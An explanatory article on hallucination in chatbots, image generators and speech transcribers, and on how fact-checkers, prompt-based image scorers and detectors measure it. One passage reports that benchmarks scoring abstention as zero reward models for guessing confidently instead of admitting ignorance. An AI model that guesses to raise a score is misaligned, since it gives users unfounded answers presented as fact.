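# Hallucination in text, images and speech transcripts, and how each can be verified

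## What counts as a hallucination in an answer, a picture and a transcript

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is fluent or realistic output that is not supported by whatever it should be faithful to. For example, a chatbot gives the wrong birthday for a real person, an image generator adds oranges to a bowl of apples, or a dictation program transcribes a sentence where the recording is silent. The term's meaning has changed over time. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) traces its use in computer vision to methods for sharpening low-resolution images, where invented detail was useful because it helped make the result realistic. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in language research the term first described machine translations unrelated to the source sentence, then summaries that went beyond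 their document, and eventually almost any confident falsehood. Each of these kinds of error needs a different check.

### How the three kinds of model produce output

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, then the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line divided into segments, one for each word, with longer segments for more probable words. Training adjusts the model to give high probability to text like that in its training data. It doesn't check that text against the world, so a high probability means that a sentence is typical, not that it is correct. Errors are most likely on facts that follow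 no pattern, such as birthdays. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in January, June and July, but his birthday is in autumn. They also prove that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after that training and before any further tuning. A model can always answer "I don't know", but most benchmarks give that answer zero, the same as a wrong one, so tuning a model for high scores favours guessing.

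Many text-to-image models, which draw a picture from a written prompt, work by diffusion. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps. At every step, a network estimates the noise in the current picture, with the prompt as an extra input. Aboulalaâ explains that the network usually makes this estimate twice, once with the real prompt and once with an empty one, and the program exaggerates the difference: guided estimate = empty estimate + s × (prompted estimate − empty estimate), with s greater than 1. This method requires a network that can draw without a prompt, which it learns to do because training occasionally replaces the prompt with a blank, according to *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models* (2025). The prompt therefore steers a process that would produce a picture anyway. In *An Exploration of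 Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) describe a consequence of this in the image generator Midjourney. "Pagpag", a Tagalog word for a dish made of scavenged leftovers, can produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. They call such results default images, because nearly identical pictures appear for unrelated prompts, and they found many of them in a collection of more than 750,000 images.

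A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text. In Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, an encoder converts the audio into a numerical representation, and a decoder then writes the transcript token by token. The decoder is in effect a language model that also takes audio as input, predicting each next word from the audio and the words already written (P(next word | audio, words so far)). When somebody speaks clearly, the audio largely determines the next word. When the audio contains no speech, the decoder can still produce a sentence from the words so far and the patterns of the language. The correct output for silence is an empty string. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that whisper-large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone and 97.0% of 600 clips of music. Counting a stray full stop as output, none of those clips produced an empty transcript.

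Whisper is no longer the most accurate recogniser, but by Zolkepli's count people still download that version about 4.6 million times a month. Other systems have the same fault. Four that *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested on noise wrote text for 25% to 35% of the files. The decoder seems to be the cause. When *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) blanked out 30% of the audio, a small Whisper model inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in loops that repeated a phrase. Wav2Vec2, a recogniser without a language model, mostly inserted phonetic garble and almost never looped. Garble is no better as a transcript, but a reader can see that it is wrong.

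### References, verifiers and two kinds of truth

A reference is what someone checks an output against. It can be the facts of the world, a source document, a prompt, a recording, or a human's written record of that recording. The verifier is the person, program or model that makes the comparison. Factuality means agreement with the facts of the world, while faithfulness means agreement with the input the model received, whether or not that input is true. *FaithLens* (2025) uses this distinction to classify language models' hallucinations. An output can be factual without being faithful, or faithful without being factual. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked for his address, replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. Someone who studies summaries would mark the reply as a hallucination because it contradicts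 the passage, while someone who studies general knowledge would mark it correct.

They propose that every evaluation specify its assumptions about what the reference is, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. The evaluator then splits the output into atomic claims, short statements that can each be verified separately, and labels each as true, false or unknown. The output is a hallucination if any claim is false. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) offers a graded version for text, images, video and audio, in which an output is a hallucination when its probability of passing the verifier's check falls below a chosen threshold.

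Liu and colleagues do not count a claim labelled "unknown" as a hallucination, but research on summaries often does. There, a sentence that the source neither states nor contradicts is an "extrinsic" hallucination, even if it happens to be true. Transcripts clearly need the stricter rule, because a sentence that nobody spoke does not belong in the record, even if it is true.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hallucination in a generated image. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (Kasaei and Rohban, 2025) limits the term to what a model adds beyond the prompt, such as a rider on a horse when the user asked only for a horse. *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering* (Lim, Choi and Shim) instead applies it to images that contradict facts about the world. Under that definition, a methane molecule with the wrong number of hydrogen atoms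 is a hallucination even if the prompt didn't mention hydrogen.

### Hallucinations and ordinary errors

Many wrong outputs are not hallucinations. A chatbot can misspell a word, and an image model can leave out an object that the user requested, which Kasaei and Rohban class as a failure to follow the prompt. In speech, the most common error is a misheard word. Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, give an example in which "millimeter roughly" was transcribed as "miller made her roughly". The result is nonsense, but it sounds similar to what was said. Another speaker read "captain lake did not look at all like a london dandy now", and the recogniser produced a passage of dialogue about an Annabel and her aunt Rachel. Frieske and Shi count this as a hallucination because it is fluent, coherent and unrelated in meaning to what the speaker said.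 They classify loops separately, such as when "indeed ah" became a long row of "ay".

Some cases are harder to classify than these. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) also counts an output as a hallucination if it significantly changes the meaning. By that rule, transcribing "take the medication" as "skip the medication", an example from *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models* (Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025), would count as a hallucination, although only one word is wrong and the topic is the same. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) report a harder case in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*. A sentence comparing a tiger's roar with the "full voiced roar of a lion" was transcribed as "the general war is not the 1st word of alien". Their language-model judge classified this as a hallucination because it is fluent and off topic, yet "war"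 sounds like "roar" and "alien" sounds like "a lion". A published hallucination rate means little unless one knows how its makers classified such cases.

### One sentence, several references

Suppose a user asks a chatbot where the Eiffel Tower is, and it answers, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome." This answer is a hallucination because it is checked against facts about the world, and the tower is in Paris.

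If a guest on a radio programme names the wrong city for the Eiffel Tower, by mistake or as a joke, and a speech recogniser writes down those words, the transcript is correct because it matches the recording. If the software had written "Paris" instead, the transcript would be wrong even though the statement would be true. This can happen in systems that pass the recogniser's text to a language model for correction. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) warns that such a corrector can insert words the speaker never said, and recommends that deployed systems mark the spans it has changed. A summary of the broadcast that repeats the wrong location as a fact is faithful to its source but false about the world.

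When someone types the sentence into an image generator, it is a legitimate request rather than a claim. A picture of the tower next to the Colosseum fulfils that request, while one of the tower by the Seine is a wrong response even though it is accurate about the world. Image models tend to revert to the familiar. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that alter a law of nature and describe the visible result. Every model they tested scored lower on these than on factual prompts. One open model, SANA 1.5, fell from 0.82 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lim and colleagues apply their factual standard only to prompts that are themselves accurate, so it does not rule out the picture with the Colosseum.

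If a speech recogniser transcribes ten seconds of silence as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", the sentence is true but still a hallucination, because nobody spoke.

Whisper tends to write "thank you for watching" over music, which is a hallucination, but the same words are correct when someone says them. A filter that always deletes the phrase will also delete it from transcripts of people who said it. Zolkepli collected 40,891 such stock phrases in 100 languages, used a speech synthesiser to voice many of them, and trained Whisper on both audio without speech, where the right output is nothing, and audio in which a voice says the phrase. In the best resulting model, the share of clips with words written over silence fell from 61.9% to 2.4%, while the share of spoken phrases it recovered rose from 69.8% to 82.7%. On real recordings without a voice, it still wrote words 47.8% of the time, down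 from 99.9%. The training could work only because it paired each phrase with audio, since the words alone don't show whether they are a hallucination.

### Three questions to ask of a reference

If the reference determines whether an output is a hallucination, then how well the output can be checked depends on whether the reference exists when someone uses the output, whether it is complete, and whether a verifier can read it.

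Liu and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended questions have no single complete reference. An evaluator has to build a limited one, such as a dated snapshot of Wikipedia, and measure whether answers are consistent with it, which is not quite the same as measuring whether they are true.

A generated picture always has a prompt that a machine can read easily, but the prompt is very incomplete. "A doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's sex or clothing, and Kasaei and Rohban object that models may keep filling the gap with a man in a white coat. Any picture of a doctor has to add some details that aren't in the prompt, so a verifier needs a rule for which additions matter.

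The recording exists at the moment of transcription and holds everything the microphone picked up, though the user may not keep it. Checking a transcript against the audio by machine is hard because the obvious tool, another speech recogniser, may fail on the same silence. Checking it against a human's transcript would be far easier, and word error rate, the standard count of wrong words, depends on having one. Outside test collections, a human transcript rarely exists, since people use speech recognisers to avoid paying for one. This is part of the background to Koudounas and colleagues' claim that speech poses a fundamentally different problem from text and images.

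### How to score a detector

A detector is a verifier that flags suspect outputs, and a few standard measures describe how well it works. Suppose 10 of 100 transcripts contain hallucinations, and a detector flags 12 transcripts, 6 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 6/12, or 50%. Its recall, the share of hallucinated transcripts that it flags, is 6/10, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 55%. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two numbers, so a detector that flags everything gets a low F1 of about 18%, with 100% recall but only 10% precision. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a detector that never flags anything would be right about 90 of the 100 transcripts, the same as this one.

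Most detectors output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. ROC AUC evaluates the scores without a threshold. It is the share of pairs, each with one hallucinated and one correct transcript, in which the hallucinated transcript has the higher score. The 10 hallucinated and 90 correct transcripts form 900 pairs, so if the hallucinated one scores higher in 765 of them, the ROC AUC is 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

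Precision falls sharply when hallucinations are rare. If the same detector checks 1,000 transcripts, 10 of which contain hallucinations, it still catches 6. But if it wrongly flags correct transcripts at the old rate of 6 in 90, it also raises 66 false alarms, and precision drops from 50% to about 8%. Recall and ROC AUC stay the same. A hallucination rate of 1% is realistic. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who ran more than 13,000 AphasiaBank clips through Whisper and found wholly invented phrases or sentences in roughly 1% of the transcripts.

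Real detectors can do much worse than the invented one. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) reports an F1 of 23.6% for a detector that relied on Whisper's own confidence signals. Sayed and colleagues tried a set of simple rules, but nearly all the flags came from one, which flagged a transcript if it shared no run of four words with the human record. On one recogniser the rules raised 185 flags, and their judge confirmed a single hallucination, a precision of 0.5%. On another, 8 of 116 flags were right, a precision of 6.9%, with an estimated recall of 22% (plausible range 7% to 51%). Most false alarms came from short sentences with a small slip. For example, a recogniser wrote "pay" for "paid" in "Fellow wrestlers also paid tribute to luna", and the detector flagged the transcript because every four-word run in the sentence includes that word.

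## Checking a written answer against knowledge of the world

No single document holds all the facts needed to check a chatbot's answer, so a checker has to find the relevant ones itself, usually with a search engine. *FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026) demonstrates this on a bad answer to the question of whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. The answer included the correct densities, 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre for Jupiter and 0.69 for Saturn, but its conclusion was that Jupiter is less dense. Calling the whole answer true or false would hide this. Fang and Mackenzie's program instead split it into five claims, searched for evidence on each and judged three of them factual, for a score of 60%.

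### Four steps from an answer to a verdict

These programs generally work in four steps. First, a language model splits the answer into atomic claims. Second, it rewrites any claim that depends on context, for example by replacing "he" with a name. Third, the program looks for evidence, either in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or on the open web. Fourth, a language model reads each claim alongside its evidence and gives a verdict.

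The method's origin is FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. They chose biographies because these consist of specific statements that leave little room for debate. Human annotators divided each biography into atomic facts, starting from a draft by InstructGPT, and a second group looked for each fact in the English Wikipedia. The score of a biography is

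score = facts that Wikipedia supports / all facts in the biography

and a system's score is its average over the biographies it agreed to write. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%, although PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure.

Human evaluation cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses a language model to judge each claim. Its estimates of a system's score had an error below 2%. Wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out in the total, so individual verdicts may be less reliable.

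Min and colleagues define their score relative to a source that readers trust, because sources often conflict. They state that the score assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every fact matters equally. Because facts are weighted equally, getting a person's middle name wrong lowers the score as much as inventing a criminal conviction.

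SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei et al., 2024), extended the method to the open web. It reuses FActScore's instructions for splitting text, then adds two steps, one to clarify vague references and one to discard claims irrelevant to the question. Metropolitansky and Larson replicated its search procedure in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025). A language model writes a Google query for the claim and refines it after reading the results, for five queries in total. The evidence consists of the top three results from each query, up to 15 in total.

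Metropolitansky and Larson also borrowed SAFE's instructions for the verdict, because the verdicts they produced had agreed strongly with those of human annotators. SAFE is weaker at producing the list of claims to be judged. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, checked the 57 claims that SAFE took from one 19-sentence answer and found problems with 39, mostly vagueness or repetition. Larger studies found the same kinds of fault.

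SAFE is also slow and expensive. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that processing 100 claims one after another with GPT-4 took 35 minutes. The fixed instructions for the clarifying and relevance steps cost about $1.70 per 100 claims, not counting the text to be checked.

### Scoring completeness as well as accuracy

A score that only counts the share of supported claims rewards saying little, since an answer with one correct sentence gets 100%. SAFE's score, F1@K, also takes into account how much the answer contains. If S is the number of supported claims, N the number of unsupported claims, and K the number of supported claims that a full answer should have, then

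precision P = S / (S + N)

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

and the score is 0 if S is 0. Suppose an answer has 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims, and K is 64. Its precision is 40/50 = 0.80, its recall is 40/64 = 0.625, and F1@K is 2 × 0.80 × 0.625 / (0.80 + 0.625), or about 0.70.

If the chatbot writes a longer answer with 64 supported and 16 unsupported claims, precision is still 0.80, but recall rises to 1 and the score to 0.89, even though the answer contains six more unsupported claims. An answer with 200 supported and 50 unsupported claims would also score 0.89, because recall cannot exceed 1 and the formula has no penalty for excessive length.

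The choice of K therefore matters a great deal. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that models produced for each type of question, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. With these values, an earlier version of GPT-3.5 scored 56.0 out of 100 and a later one 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to the later version's shorter answers, which averaged about 9 sentences rather than 16. But some users would prefer shorter answers, and Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of a long text were less accurate than those near the start.

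Wan and colleagues object that K is circular, since it comes from the claim counts of the same programs that do the checking. They replace it with K′, the number of claims that human annotators would take from that particular answer, and use a different recall:

R = 2 / (1 + e^(γ|S − K′|))

Here γ is a constant that sets how fast the value falls. Recall is 1 when S equals K′ and drops as S moves away from it in either direction. This stops a program from raising the score by counting the same fact five times. It doesn't stop a chatbot from rambling, because an answer full of distinct but trivial facts also has a high K′.

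A more direct way to measure completeness is to list the facts that a good answer should include. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such lists for 1,096 questions in *VERIFACT*. One question was why English is not the official language of the United States. Llama 3.1 70B replied, correctly at the time, that the country had no official language at the federal level, but it didn't explain why. The answer's precision was 100% and its recall was 34%.

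Recall of this kind depends heavily on whose answers the listed facts come from. For 447 questions from Reddit, the facts came from popular human answers, and GPT-4o covered 17% of those facts. For the other questions, the facts came from the answers of four language models, and GPT-4o covered 77%. GPT-4o was one of those four models, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues warn may inflate its result.

### Extracting claims that a search can settle

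SAFE extracts claims from nearly every sentence, including those with nothing to check. Song and colleagues give the examples "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number", along with four overlapping claims about Longwood House, the first of which is that it is a place. Opinions lower the score because no page can confirm them, and trivial claims raise it because they are easy to confirm.

Their own checker, VeriScore, extracts only claims about a particular event or state, with the time, place and other details needed to identify it. It reads the neighbouring sentences during extraction, so it can fill in names then and skip SAFE's separate clarifying step. Three annotators compared its claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The number of claims it extracted also varied sensibly with the type of text, from about two per sentence in biographies to almost none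 in short stories.

VeriScore discards too much verifiable information. Metropolitansky and Larson divided sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers into separate pieces of information and tested which pieces were covered by the claims each program extracted. VeriScore covered only 56% of the verifiable pieces. SAFE covered 87%, but it left out only 26% of the unverifiable ones. Their own program, Claimify, covered 88% of the verifiable pieces and left out 89% of the unverifiable ones. GPT-4o did the labelling, and the researchers agreed with 97% of its decisions on coverage in a sample of 80 sentences.

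Claimify first removes the unverifiable parts of a sentence, then looks for ambiguity. For example, if a sentence credits AI with advances in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at two companies, it may mean that both companies made both advances or that each made one. If the context doesn't settle the question, Claimify drops the sentence. This happened to at most 5.4% of sentences with each model tested. Dropping the sentence prevents a verdict on something the chatbot may not have meant, but it also leaves any clear parts unchecked.

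Making a claim understandable on its own can take more than replacing pronouns. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which a guest, John Smith, argues for government regulation. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search might find him opposing regulation of healthcare, and the checker would then reject an accurate report of the podcast. They propose judging a claim by whether missing context changes the verdict. The tester writes a second version with all the context included, searches for evidence on both, and compares the results. By this test, 81% of Claimify's claims were satisfactory, compared with 78% for SAFE and VeriScore. About a fifth of the claims from every program still led to a different verdict than the full version did, or to evidence about the wrong thing.

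Missing context usually makes an answer look better than it is. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe an answer about what would happen to the price of gold if nobody wanted it for jewellery. SAFE extracted the claim "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more" without the condition. In a sample of 451 SAFE claims, about 13% were incomplete, and half of those were missing a condition. SAFE also missed about one causal or temporal link per answer. An answer can describe two events correctly but be wrong that one caused the other, and a checker can't find that error if it doesn't extract the link.

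Their checker, VeriFact, starts from SAFE's claims. Three language models look for incomplete claims and missing links, and a model then rewrites the claims or adds new ones. On a test set, 22.5% of VeriFact's claims were incomplete, compared with 56.7% of SAFE's, and the number of missing links fell from 1.22 to 0.76 per answer. These figures probably overstate VeriFact's advantage, because the researchers chose answers on which SAFE did badly, and the judge, GPT-4o, is also one of VeriFact's three models. This problem doesn't affect a separate result, in which people restored the missing context by hand and the verdict changed for 24.9% of the corrected claims. Far fewer claims were then supported, and more were contradicted.

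### The cost and stability of searching

Many checkers judge a claim from search previews, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link. Wan and colleagues found that these previews averaged about 24 words and were often cut off mid-sentence, while the pages behind them averaged about 7,000 words. Their checker, FaStfact, downloads the pages and picks out the relevant passages. To offset the extra work, it extracts claims from many sentences at once and skips the search for claims that the extracting model judges with high confidence from memory.

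FaStfact and older checkers each scored 400 long answers that people had also annotated. All the checkers used the same language model. The scores below are F1 with K′, and the best checker is the one whose score is closest to the human score, not the one with the highest score. FacTool is a checker from 2023.

| Checker | Average score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.792 | – |
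| FaStfact | 0.780 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 22,848 |
| FActScore's method with Google Search | 0.919 | 7,893 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 49,622 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | 4,480 |

All the older programs were too generous, and SAFE used almost nine times as many tokens as FaStfact. But FaStfact's average score is closer to the human average than its scores on each type of question are to the human scores, because its errors partly cancel out. It gave biographies 0.677 when people gave them 0.522, and open-ended questions 0.774 when people gave them 0.889. On biographies, its exact verdict matched the human one for only 69% of claims.

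When the checking model judges from memory, it relies on what it learned in training instead of an outside reference. If it learned the same mistake as the chatbot, it may approve that mistake. A high confidence threshold lowers this risk only to the extent that the checker is less confident when it is wrong.

A different weakness of searching is that the evidence can change between runs. Fang and Mackenzie point out that a commercial search engine's results may vary with the date, the location and the version of the service, so the same answer can get a different score next month and nobody can tell why. Their program, FactSearch, uses a search tool that runs on the user's own computer and combines results from five public search engines. It writes two queries per claim, to avoid finding evidence for only one side, and shows the user its evidence and reasoning. Checking a typical answer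 with five claims costs about 1.8 cents.

On 50 questions, FactSearch judged 91.1% of claims correctly using GPT-4, compared with 84.1% for FacTool. With GPT-5.2, FactSearch reached 92.7%. The comparison with FacTool is inexact because Fang and Mackenzie took FacTool's figures from the 2023 paper, and both GPT-4 and the web may have changed since.

Fang and Mackenzie did not report running the same claims twice, so it is unclear how much more stable FactSearch is. Users control the settings, but the results come from outside search engines, and they accept that the results will change over time. Liu, Zhang and colleagues solved the problem more simply for their benchmark by saving the web pages and giving every model's checker the same copies. This makes tests repeatable, but the copies go out of date, and a user with a new question still needs a new search.

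### Misleading citations and repeated mistakes

A chatbot's citation can be real and still not support the claim next to it. Min and colleagues found little correlation between PerplexityAI's citations and its accuracy. Wikipedia has the same problem. One of its articles stated that the film *Kick* won Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for a debut director, but the news article it cited didn't support this, and a table in Wikipedia listed only one award. PerplexityAI repeated the claim, and a checker that stopped at the first matching sentence in Wikipedia would have approved it.

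Four-step checkers aren't designed to catch bad citations. They check whether any page supports a claim, so they may find support on another page and approve a claim whose own citation doesn't support it. Catching the bad citation requires limiting the evidence to the cited page, which turns the task into a check against a supplied document.

Some true claims have no page to support them, or none that a search finds. Song and colleagues' checker rejected the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The researchers' own extensive search found no evidence for or against it. Broad judgements are hard to check for a similar reason. The claim that a general's leadership ensured the success of an exercise may be a fair conclusion from many documents, but no single preview will state it. Even when the evidence exists, a checker may look in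 the wrong place. Min and colleagues' annotators rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* because his Wikipedia page didn't mention it, although the newspaper's page did.

A false claim that many pages repeat is probably the hardest case. Suppose a news site prints the wrong founding year for a company and twenty others copy it. A search returns results that all agree, and the checker approves the claim. More queries would only find more copies. Asking the chatbot the same question several times wouldn't help either if it learned the wrong year from those pages. The independence of the sources matters, but a checker that only compares a claim with the text of each result doesn't test it. Fang and Mackenzie suggest scoring the reliability of sources, but leave this to future work.

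When sources disagree, their program marks the claim as not factual. This catches a repeated mistake only if at least one page in the results corrects it. However, FactSearch's precision on whole answers was 76.9%, compared with 87.5% for FacTool, and Fang and Mackenzie traced the difference to claims on which sources such as Wikipedia and news outlets disagreed. They consider it safer to reject a true claim than to accept an invented one. That is reasonable for a medical question, but rejecting true claims would be annoying in a tool that interrupts people while they write.

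### "No evidence found" does not mean "false"

In all these cases, it matters what a checker reports when it cannot confirm a claim. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results. The results supported 176 claims (55%), contradicted 9 (2.8%) and were inconclusive for the other 135 (about 42%), nearly always because they didn't mention some part of the claim.

VeriScore combines contradicted and inconclusive claims into one category, "unsupported". FaStfact's verifier distinguishes between refuted claims, claims with conflicting evidence and claims with too little evidence, but the final score treats them all as "non-supported". FactSearch has only two verdicts, "factual" and "not factual". It labeled a statement that vaccines produce better immunity than natural infection "not factual" because this is often but not always true.

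VeriScore's 45% of unsupported claims should therefore not be read as a hallucination rate. Even if every verdict in the sample was right, the share of false claims could be anywhere from 2.8% to 45%. A score that combines the categories can still be useful for comparing two chatbots on the same questions if evidence for their true claims is equally easy to find. This may not hold if one writes about more obscure subjects.

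A claim's absence from a source can suggest that the claim is false. The evidence is stronger when the source would be likely to mention the fact if it were true. PerplexityAI wrote that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Min and colleagues counted this as an error because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentioned it. A film's page usually lists its main cast, so the omission is evidence against the claim. They also counted as an error a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity, because his page mentioned no donations. That is weaker evidence, since people often give to charity without anyone adding it to Wikipedia.

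### Tests with an answer key

A tester can avoid searching by asking only questions whose answers are already on file. A program can then easily compare the model's answer with the stored one. However, an answer key can't check a reply to a new question from a user. It measures how often a model makes mistakes on a test, which gives a user only a general idea of how far to trust the model.

AA-Omniscience is a test of this kind from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Like Kalai and colleagues, Artificial Analysis (2025) complained at the test's launch that most benchmarks encourage guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a language model wrote the original version's 6,000 questions, in six subject areas, from academic and industry sources. The current version has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.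 Each tested model answers them once, in its own words and without tools such as web search.

The test's "hallucination rate" is how often the model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know, counting only the questions it didn't answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, guesses wrongly on 10 and declines to answer 30, its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%, although only 10% of all its replies are wrong.

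Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from late October, gives a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The 59% is not the share of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers that are false. The November article ranks the model second among all models for the share of questions it answers correctly.

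An earlier comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (September 2026), reports both measures for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. At maximum effort, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 51%, so it was wrong on about 51% of the remaining 37%, or 19% of all questions. At high effort, Argon answered 50% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 15%, so it was wrong on about 7.5% of all questions. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives about 44 for Astra and 42 for Argon, close to the firm's published overall scores of 43 and 42. A user who can easily check the answers might prefer Astra, while one who can't would be safer with Argon.

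A low hallucination rate alone doesn't prove that a model is good, since a model that declined to answer every question would score 0%. At one point, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, while much larger models had the highest accuracy.

Argon's fall from 15% to 4% in a month may also partly reflect a change in the test. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version that dropped questions that were public or had become too easy, added others, and corrected ones that were ambiguous or wrong. Those corrections show that an answer key can contain mistakes, which may cause a correct answer to be counted as a hallucination.

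Rates from different tests are even harder to compare. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% in its launch announcement, then changed the figure to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at 51% that month.

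## Checking a picture against its prompt

A program that checks a generated picture can use the prompt as its reference, so it doesn't have to search for one as it would to check a chatbot's answer. The hard part is identifying what the picture shows. Most current methods do this with a vision-language model, which takes an image and text and answers questions about the image.

### From a similarity score to a list of questions

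The oldest method still in wide use is CLIPScore. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced it for judging captions of existing images, and researchers later used it to judge images made from text. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. One network turns the picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for the prompt. The embeddings of a picture and a fitting description point in similar directions. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula:

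CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image, text), 0)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so a cosine of 0.3 gives a score of 0.75. The calculation takes very little compute, but a single number doesn't show which part of the prompt is missing from the picture. *GenEval* (2023) also found that such scores don't correlate strongly with human judgement for complex prompts.

*TIFA* (2023) replaced the single number with questions. A language model reads the prompt and writes yes/no and multiple-choice questions with the expected answers. A vision-language model then answers them from the picture, and the score is the share it gets right. This reverses FActScore's method, since TIFA splits the reference (the prompt) and looks for each piece in the output (the picture). TIFA can therefore find omissions and contradictions, but its questions don't cover content that the prompt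 didn't mention.

*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023), or DSG, also checks a picture by asking questions about it, but it uses only yes/no questions that don't overlap and records which ones depend on others. For example, a question about a dog's colour depends on whether there is a dog. A "yes" to a question counts only if every question it depends on also got a "yes".

VQAScore, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, went back to a single number. It asks a vision-language model one question about the whole prompt and uses the probability that the model gives to the word "Yes":

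VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this image show {prompt}? Answer in one word, Yes or No.")

### One prompt worked through

The prompt "a red cube on a blue sphere, to the left of two dogs" yields eight yes/no questions, and the table shows the answers for two faulty pictures. One picture is correct except that the sphere is green. The other has no sphere, and the cube sits on a blue cushion.

| Question | Depends on | Green sphere | No sphere, plain list | No sphere, with dependencies |
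|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cube? | – | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. Is the cube red? | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3. Is there a sphere? | – | yes | no | no |
| 4. Is the sphere blue? | 3 | no | yes | no |
| 5. Is the cube on the sphere? | 1, 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 6. Are there dogs? | – | yes | yes | yes |
| 7. Are there exactly two dogs? | 6 | yes | yes | yes |
| 8. Is the cube to the left of the dogs? | 1, 6 | yes | yes | yes |
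| Score | | 7/8 | 7/8 | 5/8 |

The plain list gives both pictures 0.875 if the vision-language model correctly reports that there is no sphere but then accepts the cushion as the blue thing under the cube. With dependencies, questions 4 and 5 also fail because the sphere is missing, and that picture's score drops to 0.625. VQAScore would give each picture a single probability, perhaps 0.3 and 0.2, without showing where the fault is.

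Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, tested whether the dependencies matter by training an image generator to score well on such checklists, once with the dependency rule and once without it. A vision-language model then compared pictures from the two versions, and the one trained without the rule won only 45.8% of the comparisons. The difference is modest, but it was the largest drop from any change they made to the checklist.

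### Agreement with human judgement

To test these methods, Han, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *EvalMuse-40K*, collected 40,000 pictures that 20 generators had made from 4,000 prompts. Half of the prompts came from real users, and GPT-4 wrote the other half to test skills such as counting. At least three people rated how well each picture matched its prompt on a five-point scale and marked whether it showed each element of the prompt. If their ratings differed by two points or more, Han and colleagues had the picture rated again.

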